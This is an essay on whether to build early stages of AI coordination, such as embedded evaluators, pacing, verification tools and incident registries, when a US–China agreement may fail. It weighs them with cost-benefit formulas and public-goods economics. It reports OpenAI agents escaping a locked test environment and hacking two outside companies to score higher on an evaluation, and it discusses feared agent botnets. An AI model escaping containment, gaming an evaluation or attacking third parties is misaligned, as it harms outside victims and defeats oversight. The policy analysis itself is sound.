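# Whether to build the early stages of international AI coordination when the later stages may fail

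## The staged plans and the argument against starting them

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) covers the inspections, shared rules and agreements through which companies and governments jointly try to manage the risks of the most capable AI models. Several prominent plans for it proceed in stages, from measures that a single company or a group of democracies can take on its own to an agreement between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Opponents doubt that China will ever sign or keep such an agreement, and many of them conclude that nobody should take the opening measures either.

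On 8 September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, 2026, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*). Four days later, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry slow down in three steps, involving China only in the last. Amodei's own view in January had been close to Bessent's. He thought a slowdown was impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*.

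### The terms of the dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time and the companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies train and run their models on compute, the chips and computing capacity in their data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay from November 2025, divides the contest between the United States and China into compute, models, and applications such as manufacturing and weapons. The staged plans deal with models and, through export controls, with compute. The United States currently has a lead, which in this debate means the time by which one side's best models are ahead of the other's, usually given in months.

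Much of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A model that writes code and runs experiments helps its developers finish the next model sooner, and that model helps them more, so progress can speed up with each round. Amodei uses the term for something that has already started across the industry. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, uses it only for a model that improves itself autonomously, which it thinks could come in the near future. Anyone who wants to cap recursive self-improvement has to choose between these meanings, because a cap on the broader kind would affect work that AI companies do every day.

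Pacing means improving capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Under Amodei's version, companies keep training models but take enough time to align them (roughly, to make them reliably do what their developers intend) and to build safeguards, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. A pause would stop training altogether. In a follow-up essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He saw little sense in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now believes that an extra year or two, well used, would greatly reduce the risk.

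It is less clear how anyone would know that the frontier had slowed. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still thinks pacing is better than a pause. His point matters for verification, which is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. An inspector based inside a company and a satellite that counts missiles both need something definite to look at.

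Amodei's essay responds to a speed-up in AI progress, which he dates to about the summer of 2026 and attributes mainly to recursive self-improvement, and to a break-in that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own agents got out of a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

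### Three steps, four levels

Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team of outside assessors, from a body such as the nonprofit METR, lasting access close to an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that evaluators at Anthropic would get desks, badges, company laptops, and permissions mostly comparable to those of the company's internal risk teams. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A company can take this step without anyone else's consent. Anthropic committed to it at once and called on governments to require it of the other companies. Puel describes this as a modest commitment and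 the first unilateral one of its kind by any AI laboratory.

The next step, democratic coordination, requires competing companies to agree, but it does not require China's agreement. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to what Amodei calls "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this also needs governments, because rivals who agree to hold back a product may break competition law. Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional writing in The New Indian Express, describes the remedy as an antitrust waiver. The Indian Express reports that Amodei also wants legislation, but that he says laws take time and companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime.

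Global coordination is the step that needs Beijing. The United States and other democracies would try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, so far as that is possible, and would have to take the difficulty of verification seriously. Sinha counts four ascending levels in this part of the plan, and The Indian Express gives their content:

1. a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons;
2. testing of powerful models before release, for cybersecurity, biological and alignment risks;
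3. a mutually agreed "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement;
4. a full pause.

The Indian Express reports that Amodei considers the full pause unlikely because it would be extremely difficult to verify. He cites SALT, the arms limitation talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, as a precedent for the speed limit. Sinha finds the comparison weak because SALT capped missiles, which satellites can count, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. If Sinha is right, the difficulty that makes Amodei doubt a pause also applies to the speed limit, though it need not apply to the lower levels. Two governments could ban AI help with biological weapons and enforce the ban on their own companies without knowing how fast the other's models were improving, although each would still have to wonder whether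 the other was enforcing the ban.

Amodei adds that the steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order" and that some may be much harder than others. Work on them has already begun out of order. In September the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, two months before Amodei published even an outline of the American legislation he has in mind. He applauds the move in a footnote to his second essay.

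The other half of the plan is to keep China behind. Amodei backs tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and against remote use of data centres abroad, and protection against the theft of models. He also wants to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer cheaply copies a stronger model's abilities by training on its outputs. His reason, which Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, is that "Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead" that American companies hold, and if they slow by more than that, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Amodei also argues that widening the lead over the next three to five years could leave both sides more room to negotiate.

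Sinha objects that under the essay's proposal, the United States would have to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It could do both if export controls slow China more than pacing slows the United States. Amodei's critics and supporters disagree more about the size of these two effects than about the logic.

Staged thinking of this sort also appears outside Anthropic. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies agree on shared safety bars, and who wants governments everywhere to make international coordination on AI development a top priority. Like Amodei's sequence, Pachocki's begins with individual companies and widens from there, but its first step is slowing down rather than inspection.

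### The July letter

Both men had signed a shorter text some weeks before, an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter appeared on 28 July 2026 and had more than 1,200 signatures a day later (Nolan, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies.

The signers' central request was for the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Nolan explains, they wanted the means to slow down in case that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down that summer. The Center for American Progress notes that the letter left the pacing mechanisms undefined.

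That gap made the letter easy to sign but hard to assess. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist and Khan try to reconstruct the letter's reasoning as three implicit claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good way to deal with those risks. Fist and Khan are wary of slowing AI because it might delay cures and cheap labour, but they support what they call low-regret actions, meaning preparations that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. One can therefore accept the letter's request while opposing any slowdown at present. People who respond to the letter by rejecting a pause are objecting to something its signers did not ask for.

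### Three premises and a conclusion

The argument against starting is usually compressed into a sentence, as Bessent's was. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Only an agreement that includes China removes the danger.
2. China will not agree to one, or will sign and not comply.
3. Early stages slow only those who join them.
4. So companies and democratic governments should not build the early stages.

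President Trump gave the motive for the whole argument when he said in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The New Indian Express. The same column quotes Bessent as saying that if China took the lead "nothing else would matter", and reports that Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* attributes the president's refusal of a slowdown to fear of losing ground to China. These statements respond to slowing or pausing in general, and Bessent's remark about the Chinese, made six weeks after the July letter, did not mention the letter by name. They apply to the letter only if building the tools for a slowdown leads to using them. An opponent may reasonably suspect that it would, but that further claim needs its own support.

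Oddly, Amodei accepts much of the argument. Anthropic stated, in a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, that a meaningful slowdown or pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries. In a June 2026 interview with Good Morning America, Amodei said that every relevant player, including geopolitical adversaries, would have to agree to a pause and that it would have to be verifiable. "I don't trust China at all," he added. In his remark about the lead, he concedes that restraint among democracies binds only democracies. He disagrees with Bessent about what follows, and said in the same interview that "we should be willing to at least try."

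The weak point, if there is one, is the step from the premises to the conclusion. Even if only an agreement with China can remove the danger entirely, embedded evaluators in American companies could still remove part of it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, for example, and inspecting the test they escaped from would not have required China's agreement. To conclude that the early stages should not be built, an opponent must also claim either that a partial reduction in danger is worth nothing, or that the early stages would give up so much of the lead that the world would be worse off than if nobody had started. Bessent's and Trump's remarks rest on the fear of losing the lead. This second claim is much stronger than the first because it doesn't assume that safety work is useless unless it is complete.

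The fear of losing the lead assumes that if the United States slowed down, Chinese companies would continue at roughly the same rate and eventually overtake it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes this as the common intuition but disputes it, arguing that Chinese developers move fast partly because they follow American ones closely. If that is right, the early stages would also slow some developers that never joined.

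The claim that China "will not agree or will not comply" also combines two failures with different consequences. If China refuses, Washington will know and can adjust its own restraint, but if China signs and cheats, American companies may keep holding back because they believe their rivals are doing the same. Better verification protects against cheating but not refusal, so evaluators and monitoring technology will not fully satisfy an opponent of the plans who fears both.

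Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, questions whether the people who make the argument would accept any answer to it. Qian calls their case the "but China" bundle, a set of claims about Chinese talent, electricity, data and other matters that people use to argue against American regulation. On a visit to Washington, several people told Qian that the United States should first get further ahead and would then be more comfortable with pacing. Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead counts as large enough, people can use this argument to postpone pacing indefinitely. Qian's complaint about how people use the argument is fair, but it does not show that the argument is wrong in a given year, when the lead has a particular size and a proposed slowdown has particular drawbacks.

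Some opponents would object even if China signed. *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), an opinion piece in the conservative outlet The Blaze, warns that large firms absorb compliance costs more easily than new competitors, and that a multinational regime could import foreign restrictions on speech. Sinha reports that the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, says the two leading companies need no permission to slow down and that legal liability already makes misbehaving models expensive. Sinha answers that the July agents attacked third parties, whose losses customers do not consider in their choices, and that liability is the right instrument but applies only after the damage is done. The same column reports that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company called Trump in August and stopped a proposed self-regulatory body for the industry,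 arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories. These objections concern who gains from regulation at home, so a forecast about China does not affect them.

### A forecast of failure and a failure

Saying that the later stage "fails" may mean that it is expected to fail or that it already has. At the end of 2026 this can only be a forecast, because the United States and China have not agreed on a limit on AI development that could have collapsed. There is plenty of discouraging evidence. Trump rejected a slowdown, and Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook", a phrase Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The incident hotline is a small piece of evidence on the other side. It doesn't limit anyone's models, but it did require the two governments to deal with each other about AI.

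The Center for American Progress points out that Bessent ruled out a pause on the assumption that China would not engage. The think tank leaves open whether Chinese cooperation would change his mind, and his remark does not settle it.

The distinction changes what an opponent has to prove. After an actual breakdown, a government would know that the early stages must be worth having on their own, and it could ask whether to keep or dismantle what it had built. If the breakdown is only forecast, the government also has to ask how certain the predicted failure is, which of the four levels the forecast covers, and whether the early stages would change the odds. A person may be nearly certain that the world will never agree to a full pause and still be quite hopeful about a ban on AI help with biological weapons. Amodei seems to hold both views, so quoting his doubts about the pause as evidence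 that global coordination as a whole will fail misreads him.

On Amodei's estimates, the danger could arrive well before a deal with China. He worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one in July could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He expects a wider lead to improve the prospects for negotiation over three to five years. Someone who is sure that talks will fail and someone who is sure that they will succeed in 2030 therefore both have to decide what American companies should do in 2027. Either estimate may be wrong, and the gap will seem much less urgent to a sceptic who thinks the botnet fear is inflated.

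### Slowing and inspecting

The claim that early stages "slow only those who join them" assumes that early stages slow someone. Limits on compute, or on using AI to automate AI research, are designed to slow the companies that accept them. But embedded evaluators, incident reports and hotlines provide information, and a company can accept all of them while training its next model at full speed. The July letter is in this second group because it called for tools to be developed and did not call for any slowdown.

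Release delays fall in between. ChinaTalk's article distinguishes pacing from a rule under which laboratories keep building but hold new models back longer for safety tests, because capabilities inside the company still grow at the same rate. Such a rule costs the company sales, but it is doubtful whether it would shrink the country's lead, since Chinese developers would also wait longer for new American models to learn from.

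The objection about the lead is weak against measures that only provide information, and one-sided adherence to them sometimes even has advantages. The Center for American Progress proposed that both countries publish their research on aligning and controlling AI models, and considered what would happen if only the United States did. Chinese companies would get the research free and might build it into the models they release for anyone to download, which would make the United States somewhat safer. The think tank applied this reasoning only to alignment and control, and would keep other American AI technology from China.

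Evaluators are a less clear case than published research. Amodei wants them partly so that later promises to slow down can be verified, so an opponent of slowing down may see them as the first step toward it. Evaluators can also cause delay themselves, if they find a fault in a training process and the company stops to repair it. But this happens only when there is a fault to find, and the length of the delay depends on the repair, whereas a fixed limit on the rate of progress would delay careful and careless companies equally.

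## How to tell whether an early stage is worth building alone

Embedded evaluators and a cap on automated AI research differ both in what they protect and in what they cost, so a general verdict on early stages will be wrong about some of them. The same calculation works for each one, however. Compare two futures that differ only in whether companies and democratic governments build the stage, and build it if

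v − c + (q1 − q0)·W > 0

The symbols have these meanings:

- v is the standalone value, the good that the early stage does if no later stage ever follows.
- c is the cost, which includes money, delay and any harm that comes from a smaller lead.
- q1 is the chance that the later stage succeeds if the early stage exists.
- q0 is the chance that the later stage succeeds if the early stage does not exist.
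- W is what a successful later stage would add.

The values v, c and W must share a unit, such as percentage points of catastrophic risk or any other scale on which one can weigh a safer year against a lost month of lead. With the early stage in place, the world gains v, loses c and has a probability q1 of gaining W, for an average of v − c + q1·W. Without it, the average is q0·W. The early stage is worth building if the difference, v − c + (q1 − q0)·W, is positive.

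The formula assumes that W is the same size in both futures. A treaty might add less where national rules already achieved some of what it would require, and then the formula slightly overstates the value of the early stage. The error is small when a deal is unlikely, which is the case in dispute.

If the later stage is sure to fail whatever anyone does, q1 and q0 are both zero, the last term disappears, and the test becomes v > c. Someone who is certain that Beijing will never sign therefore still has to estimate v and c to decide whether to build. The last term also disappears if the chance of a deal is 40% both with and without the early stage, because only the difference between the two chances counts. Even if Bessent's forecast about China is right, it removes only one possible reason to build the early stage.

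The forecast can still matter by changing c. If China never joins, the United States would be holding back with no agreed end and no matching Chinese restraint, so a one-sided slowdown may do a lot of harm. But an opponent who argues this way has to say how much of the American lead a particular measure would use up and what harm would follow.

### Two good reasons to decline

An early stage that does more harm than good on its own is not worth building if it doesn't raise the chance of a deal, but even a fairly small increase in that chance can justify it if the deal is valuable enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that democracies are considering a strict compute cap whose own benefit (v) is 3 and whose downside (c) is 5, and that a deal is worth 100 (W). If the chance of a deal is 10% with or without the cap, the sum is 3 − 5 + 0 = −2, and the democracies should not adopt it. If the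 cap raised the chance from 10% to 13%, the last term would be 3 and the sum would be +1.

It can also be right to decline a measure that is worth having by itself if it makes something better less likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pact on safety standards has a v of 6 and a c of 2, but Beijing sees it as an alliance against China and the chance of a deal falls from 20% to 15%. With W at 100, the sum is 6 − 2 − 5, or −1. If the chance had fallen by only three points, the sum would have been 1 and the pact would have been worth signing.

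Someone who thinks a deal is hopeless cannot use this second reason. If the chance of a deal was only 2%, the pact could reduce it by at most two points, which subtracts 2 and leaves a total of +2. An opponent can argue that early steps will spoil a deal with China or that no deal was ever possible, but the more firmly they believe one of these claims, the less they can rely on the other.

Fist and Khan's preference for low-regret actions is one of five criteria that their institute, IFP, sets for early policies on automated AI research. The other four are that a policy should target only serious and irreversible harms, and should avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, putting cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage, or creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

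If v > c, an early stage is worth building even if the deal later fails. The low-regret criterion is stricter, because the stage must also be worth building if the danger never comes. Stronger network security passes both tests, because it stops human hackers too. A cap on automated research might satisfy the inequality if the danger is real and still fail the criterion. The requirement about misuse covers a harm that is easy to leave out of c, because it falls on people who have no part in the contest with China.

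### Paying now for the ability to act later

Some early stages have little immediate effect but give governments a choice they would otherwise lack. Economists call the value of such a choice "option value". The analogy is to a financial option, whose buyer pays a small premium for the right, but not the obligation, to trade later at a set price.

Verification technology is the clearest example in AI policy. According to IFP, governments that wanted a reliable international agreement today would probably have to use intrusive methods such as mass inspections, or shut data centres down. Better tools would let them permit most work and check only the dangerous part. IFP lists meters that infer a data centre's type of work from its power draw, chips that can prove how their owner has used them, spot checks that rerun a sample of computations, and trusted AI inspectors that report whether a party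 has broken the agreement and then delete the data they examined. None of these is mature, and IFP counts barely 50 people in the world working on them. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the research costs 1 and an agreement is worth 40 after subtracting everyone's costs of carrying it out. Suppose also that no agreement is possible without the research (q0 = 0) and that the research has no other use (v = 0). If there is a 10% chance that both governments will come to want an agreement, the research is worth 4 on average, or 3 more than it costs. At 2.5% it breaks even, and at 1% it loses 0.6 on average. The option's value is proportional to the chance of ever using it.

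On these figures, a sceptic is right to pay nothing for this option as a way to reach an agreement with China only if the chance of success is below one in forty. Few forecasts about governments over several years deserve that much confidence. The tools may also be useful at home. IFP suggests that companies could use them to show one another that nobody is training models on certain hazardous data, such as data from experiments that make viruses more dangerous. That benefit would count towards v, and it would remain even if China refused.

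A textbook option cannot hurt its owner, who can always let it lapse, but a government may exercise an option it should have let lapse. A president with the power to slow or stop AI development might use it for bad reasons, and an opponent who fears this can fairly add that risk to c. IFP worries instead about governments being unprepared. It expects the public to demand action if serious harm appears, and thinks that unprepared politicians would then choose blunt measures such as a ban on new data centres. Which fear is better founded depends on how a particular government behaves under pressure, and neither side has much evidence about that for AI.

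### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The largest unknown in the test is usually v, the amount of good a coalition can do if an important country stays outside. Economists have a way to approach this because protection from a worldwide danger is a public good, meaning that one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's and no country can be excluded. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI and concludes, as is usual for public goods, that companies and states will supply too little safety because each can benefit from what the others pay for.

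Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the total supply of a public good need not be the sum of what people contribute. It may instead equal the smallest contribution or the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three cases with the defence of a city:

- Under total effort, the city has one wall, whose strength depends on the combined work of all the builders.
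- Under weakest link, the wall varies in height, and attackers come over at the lowest point.
- Under best shot, there are several walls, and only the highest matters.

If one builder puts in 10 units of work and the other none, the city gets 10 under total effort or best shot, and nothing under weakest link. If only an agreement that includes China removes the danger, then AI safety is a weakest-link good.

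Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply weakest-link goods much less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with players who moved in sequence and strongly confirmed it. Nobody can leave a weakest-link good to others, because any shortfall lowers everyone's protection, including one's own, whereas with a best-shot good each player can hope that somebody else will make the large contribution that protects everyone.

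Parties that are willing to match each other may still settle on a low level of protection. In Varian's model, the party with the lowest benefit-cost ratio sets the level for a weakest-link good, and everyone else does only as much, since more would be wasted. When the parties act in turn, the second matches the first only as far as it thinks the effort worthwhile. Going first can therefore help even with a weakest-link good, but only if the rival cares about the danger and was waiting for someone else to act.

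It also matters whose v is in the formula. In Varian's model, each party contributes to a common effort until the cost of adding a little more exceeds its own gain, ignoring what the others would gain. An embedded evaluator may therefore be a net loss for a company even though the country as a whole would benefit on balance. This supports Amodei's request that governments require evaluators at every frontier company, and the reasoning does not depend on China.

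### Which AI dangers fit which type

While only the leading laboratory has models capable of a certain kind of accident, preventing it depends mostly on that laboratory's own precautions, so a coalition that includes the laboratory can achieve much. OpenAI's July incident was an accident of this kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* judges that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. If so, part of v is available without a treaty or even a scientific advance. This advantage fades as other developers reach the same level, because the accident can then happen in more places. IFP estimates that Chinese models usually follow around eight months later.

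Misuse of freely downloadable models is much closer to a weakest-link problem. An attacker who wants help with a virus or a break-in needs only one sufficiently capable model without effective safeguards, so each additional developer who might publish one adds to the risk. If only some developers hold back, they do little more than delay the threat, and once such a model is out, their restraint no longer reduces that particular threat.

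Delay has some value if people use the time to prepare. In 2026, IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, by the end of the year. That left the United States about four months to strengthen its defences. A repair to widely used open-source code protects everyone who installs it, whoever wrote it, so this kind of defence is a best-shot good even though restraint on releases is a weakest-link one. A few months would help less in biology, because developing a vaccine or building a respirator factory takes longer than repairing code, and IFP thinks biological attacks are cheaper and quicker to mount than defences.

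Whether an early stage helps prevent one actor from seizing power depends on who the actor is. IFP describes a company that automates its research, keeps its best models to itself and pulls ahead of everyone else in economic strength, hacking or persuasion. Evaluators with access to an American company's internal models could notice this without Chinese cooperation. They would do nothing to stop an actor outside the coalition from seizing power, and a slowdown could do harm by leaving that actor with the most capable models. The case against starting is strongest here, because v may be close to zero while c is large.

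Alignment research comes closest to a best shot, because one laboratory that finds a reliable method and publishes it supplies everyone willing to use it. By Hirshleifer's reasoning, it is also the work that each developer is most tempted to leave to the others. Blomquist and colleagues note an exception for what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, actors who gain so much from a public good that they supply it whatever anyone else does. The United States might be one such actor. Blomquist and colleagues also caution that great powers acting separately may still provoke each other into racing, and that some safety research also makes models more capable.

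### Two developers and leakage

Most real dangers fall between Hirshleifer's types, and a simple example shows how partial participation affects them. If two developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that both avoid one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the total risk is 19%.

One developer joins a safety scheme and cuts its own risk of causing a disaster from 10% to 4%, while the other's risk stays at 10%. The chance of avoiding disaster rises to 0.96 × 0.9, or 86.4%, so the total risk falls by 5.4 points, from 19% to 13.6%. This is slightly less than the first developer's own 6-point reduction because, in some of the futures where that developer now avoids causing a disaster, the other causes one anyway.

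The outcome may be worse if the other developer responds by taking more risks. It might rush to exploit an opening, or take on work that the careful developer has given up. Leakage is the part of a coalition's restraint that outsiders undo by doing more of the restrained activity. The term is used in climate policy, where a factory may escape a carbon price by moving abroad. In the developer example, we can measure leakage as the share of the 5.4 points that disappears.

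| Careful developer's risk | Other developer's risk | Total risk | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19.0% | no scheme |
| 4% | 10% | 13.6% | 0% |
| 4% | 12% | 15.5% | 36% |
| 4% | 15.6% | 19.0% | 100% |
| 4% | 20% | 23.2% | 178% |

The scheme makes the world more dangerous only if the outsider's risk rises from 10% to more than about 15.6%. The objection that "the Chinese won't pause" describes the row in which the outsider stays at 10%, where there is no leakage and the whole gain survives. To show that restraint is useless, an opponent has to argue that it would make Chinese developers considerably more dangerous. That could happen if, for instance, a developer with less safety experience took the lead. But if ChinaTalk is right that Chinese developers progress quickly because they follow American ones, a slower American frontier might reduce their risk too. If it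 fell to 8%, the total risk would be 11.7%.

The result in this example depends heavily on the two developers' risks being independent. Suppose instead that both use the same training method, and that any flaw bad enough to defeat the more careful developer would also defeat the other. The total risk is then the larger of the two risks, which is 10% both before and after the scheme, so the careful developer has not reduced it. Shared flaws therefore bring a danger closer to the weakest-link case, where the least careful developer determines the total risk.

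Early stages are worth most while few companies can cause the harm and most of those few have joined. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing it, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 4%, that total falls by only 2.3 percentage points.

### The theory of second best

Leakage is a practical reason to doubt partial measures. A deeper reason, from welfare economics, is that part of an excellent plan may be a bad plan if the rest cannot be carried out. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best overall outcome, it should in general no longer try to meet the others, even where it can.

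Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, gives a worked case with three goods that matter equally to consumers. In the ideal economy, none of them is taxed. In his case, one good carries a 10% tax that nobody can remove, and a second carries a smaller tax that the government can abolish. Abolishing the smaller tax lowers welfare if its rate was anywhere up to 9.6%, even though doing so seems to bring the economy closer to the ideal. The two taxes had kept the taxed goods at roughly the right price relative to each other. With one tax gone, people buy too much of the good that has become cheaper and too little of the one that is still taxed. The best rate for the removable tax is about 4.6%. If the fixed tax is 100%, abolishing the other tax lowers welfare if its rate was anywhere up to 61%.

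A Chinese refusal resembles the tax that nobody can remove. A speed limit that would be ideal if both countries observed it may be too strict for the United States to observe alone, and the United States may do better with a looser limit or none. This is a better argument than the claim that partial measures are pointless, because it explains how a sensible measure can become harmful when the other country doesn't match it.

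However, the theorem applies only where the parts of the plan interact, so that the right amount of one depends on the amount of another. Schwarz explains this in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, following the philosopher David Wiens. Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, describe a drinker whom experts advise to attend Alcoholics Anonymous, avoid alcoholic friends and get rid of a whisky collection. The nearest meeting is too far away, but getting rid of the whisky still seems sensible, presumably because it helps whether or not the drinker goes to meetings.

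When American evaluators find a hole in an American test environment, fixing it is worth about as much whatever China does. The value of limiting the rate of progress depends heavily on what China does, because the main drawback is losing ground to China. Second-best reasoning, which holds that carrying out only part of a plan may be worse than doing nothing, is therefore a much stronger objection to the plans' speed limits than to their inspections and incident reports.

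The theorem also doesn't support leaving things as they are. In Lipsey's example, abolishing a removable tax of 30% would raise welfare, because 30% is well above 9.6%. Whether a partial step helps depends on the numbers. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had argued that governments that know very little should keep applying the ideal rules wherever they can. Lipsey replied that Ng's own assumptions favour keeping the status quo, and then rejected one of those assumptions as unrealistic. That left no general presumption in favour of any policy, including the status quo. Opponents of the early stages can use the theorem against someone who thinks each step towards a good plan must be good, but they still have to estimate v and c.

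Lipsey adds that economists can often judge a narrower aim, such as where to put a bridge to reduce traffic jams, without modelling the whole economy. Keeping agents inside a locked test environment is about as narrow an aim.

### Coordination among the willing

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, March 2026) is the most direct recent defence of partial coordination. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies are mostly about preventing disasters and hardly cover what different organisations would do together if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a registry, run by a public authority, where AI companies, cloud providers, operators of power grids and similar infrastructure, and government agencies would file their plans for given scenarios. Reviewers would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Mengesha considers global coordination unrealistic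 at present but thinks that a registry within one country, or between two friendly ones, would still be valuable.

He judges such arrangements by whether they improve coordination compared with the status quo, not by whether they guarantee anything. This is the right baseline, and v > c uses it too. The registry also requires little, since a minimal version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. It doesn't force anyone to slow down, as a cap on compute would, so we can infer little about a cap from a favourable verdict on the registry.

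Mengesha's main reason is that partial coordination reduces uncertainty among willing actors about what the others will do. This is convincing for emergencies. If a swarm of agents escapes, the company that built them, the cloud provider whose machines they occupy and the agency in charge all want to stop it, and each can act faster if it knows who will disconnect what. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) distinguishes coordination problems like this, where the parties' interests mostly agree, from competitive races, where they conflict. To support the claim about uncertainty, Mengesha cites a study of communication in coordination games. That study offers less support for measures whose success depends on how an unwilling competitor behaves, because willing actors can't learn this by exchanging plans with each other.

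Mengesha also draws on experiments in which players had to contribute enough to avert a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was enough. He attributes the collapse to the players' doubts about one another, which a registry could reduce. But the players were uncertain about the threshold itself, and companies with a registry would still not know how capable a model has to be before it becomes uncontrollable. Shared test results or embedded evaluators might help them find out.

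Mengesha answers the objection that local schemes are irrelevant without wider participation by arguing that durable international regimes often begin locally and grow as trust builds. Blomquist and colleagues give examples from nuclear, aviation and food safety, and mention that the Three Mile Island accident led to domestic improvements in the United States before it contributed to international standards. These cases support building early stages, though perhaps for a different reason from Mengesha's. A country that makes its own reactors and aircraft safer protects its own citizens immediately, so v could exceed c at every step even if the rest of the world never followed. The examples leave out local schemes that never spread, so they can't show how often local schemes grow into international ones.

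The *Singapore Consensus* likewise favours coalitions over single companies or countries, because AI risks are global. A coalition can be useful without including every country, but the fact that the risks are global is just as much a reason to want China in it.

Mengesha claims that imperfect mechanisms introduced soon "dominate" perfect ones introduced later. He cites the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report dangerous outbreaks, though countries still do less than they formally committed to. Institutions do need practice, and if a botnet of the kind Amodei fears could appear within a year, a flawless registry in 2030 would come too late. But the health regulations also show that governments can sign up to a system and neglect it for years.

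Early schemes may also do harm. Mengesha warns that organisations might file plans they cannot carry out, that participants might mistake a filed plan for real preparation, and that regulated companies might influence the choice of scenarios. A weak registry could delay a better one by persuading legislators that they had dealt with the problem. Starting early would then do harm that the word "dominate" leaves out. Regular exercises are the best protection Mengesha offers against this, because a company that has promised to shut down a cluster within an hour can be asked to do it.

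## What the early stages have produced so far

By early December 2026, outside evaluators had agreements to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, leaders of six technology companies had signed a safety accord at the White House, and Anthropic had pledged to slow a small part of its own development. None of these steps required anything from China. They are the first evidence of the standalone value (v) that early stages have in practice, and of how much of it companies negotiate away before an evaluator starts work.

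### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic published its terms for evaluators' access on 15 October 2026 in a post called "An update on independent evaluators". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have the access Anthropic pledged in September, which is roughly the same as its own risk teams have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

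Architecture is the exception most likely to matter for safety, since it can affect how a model reasons and how well anyone can monitor it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six evaluators work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work.

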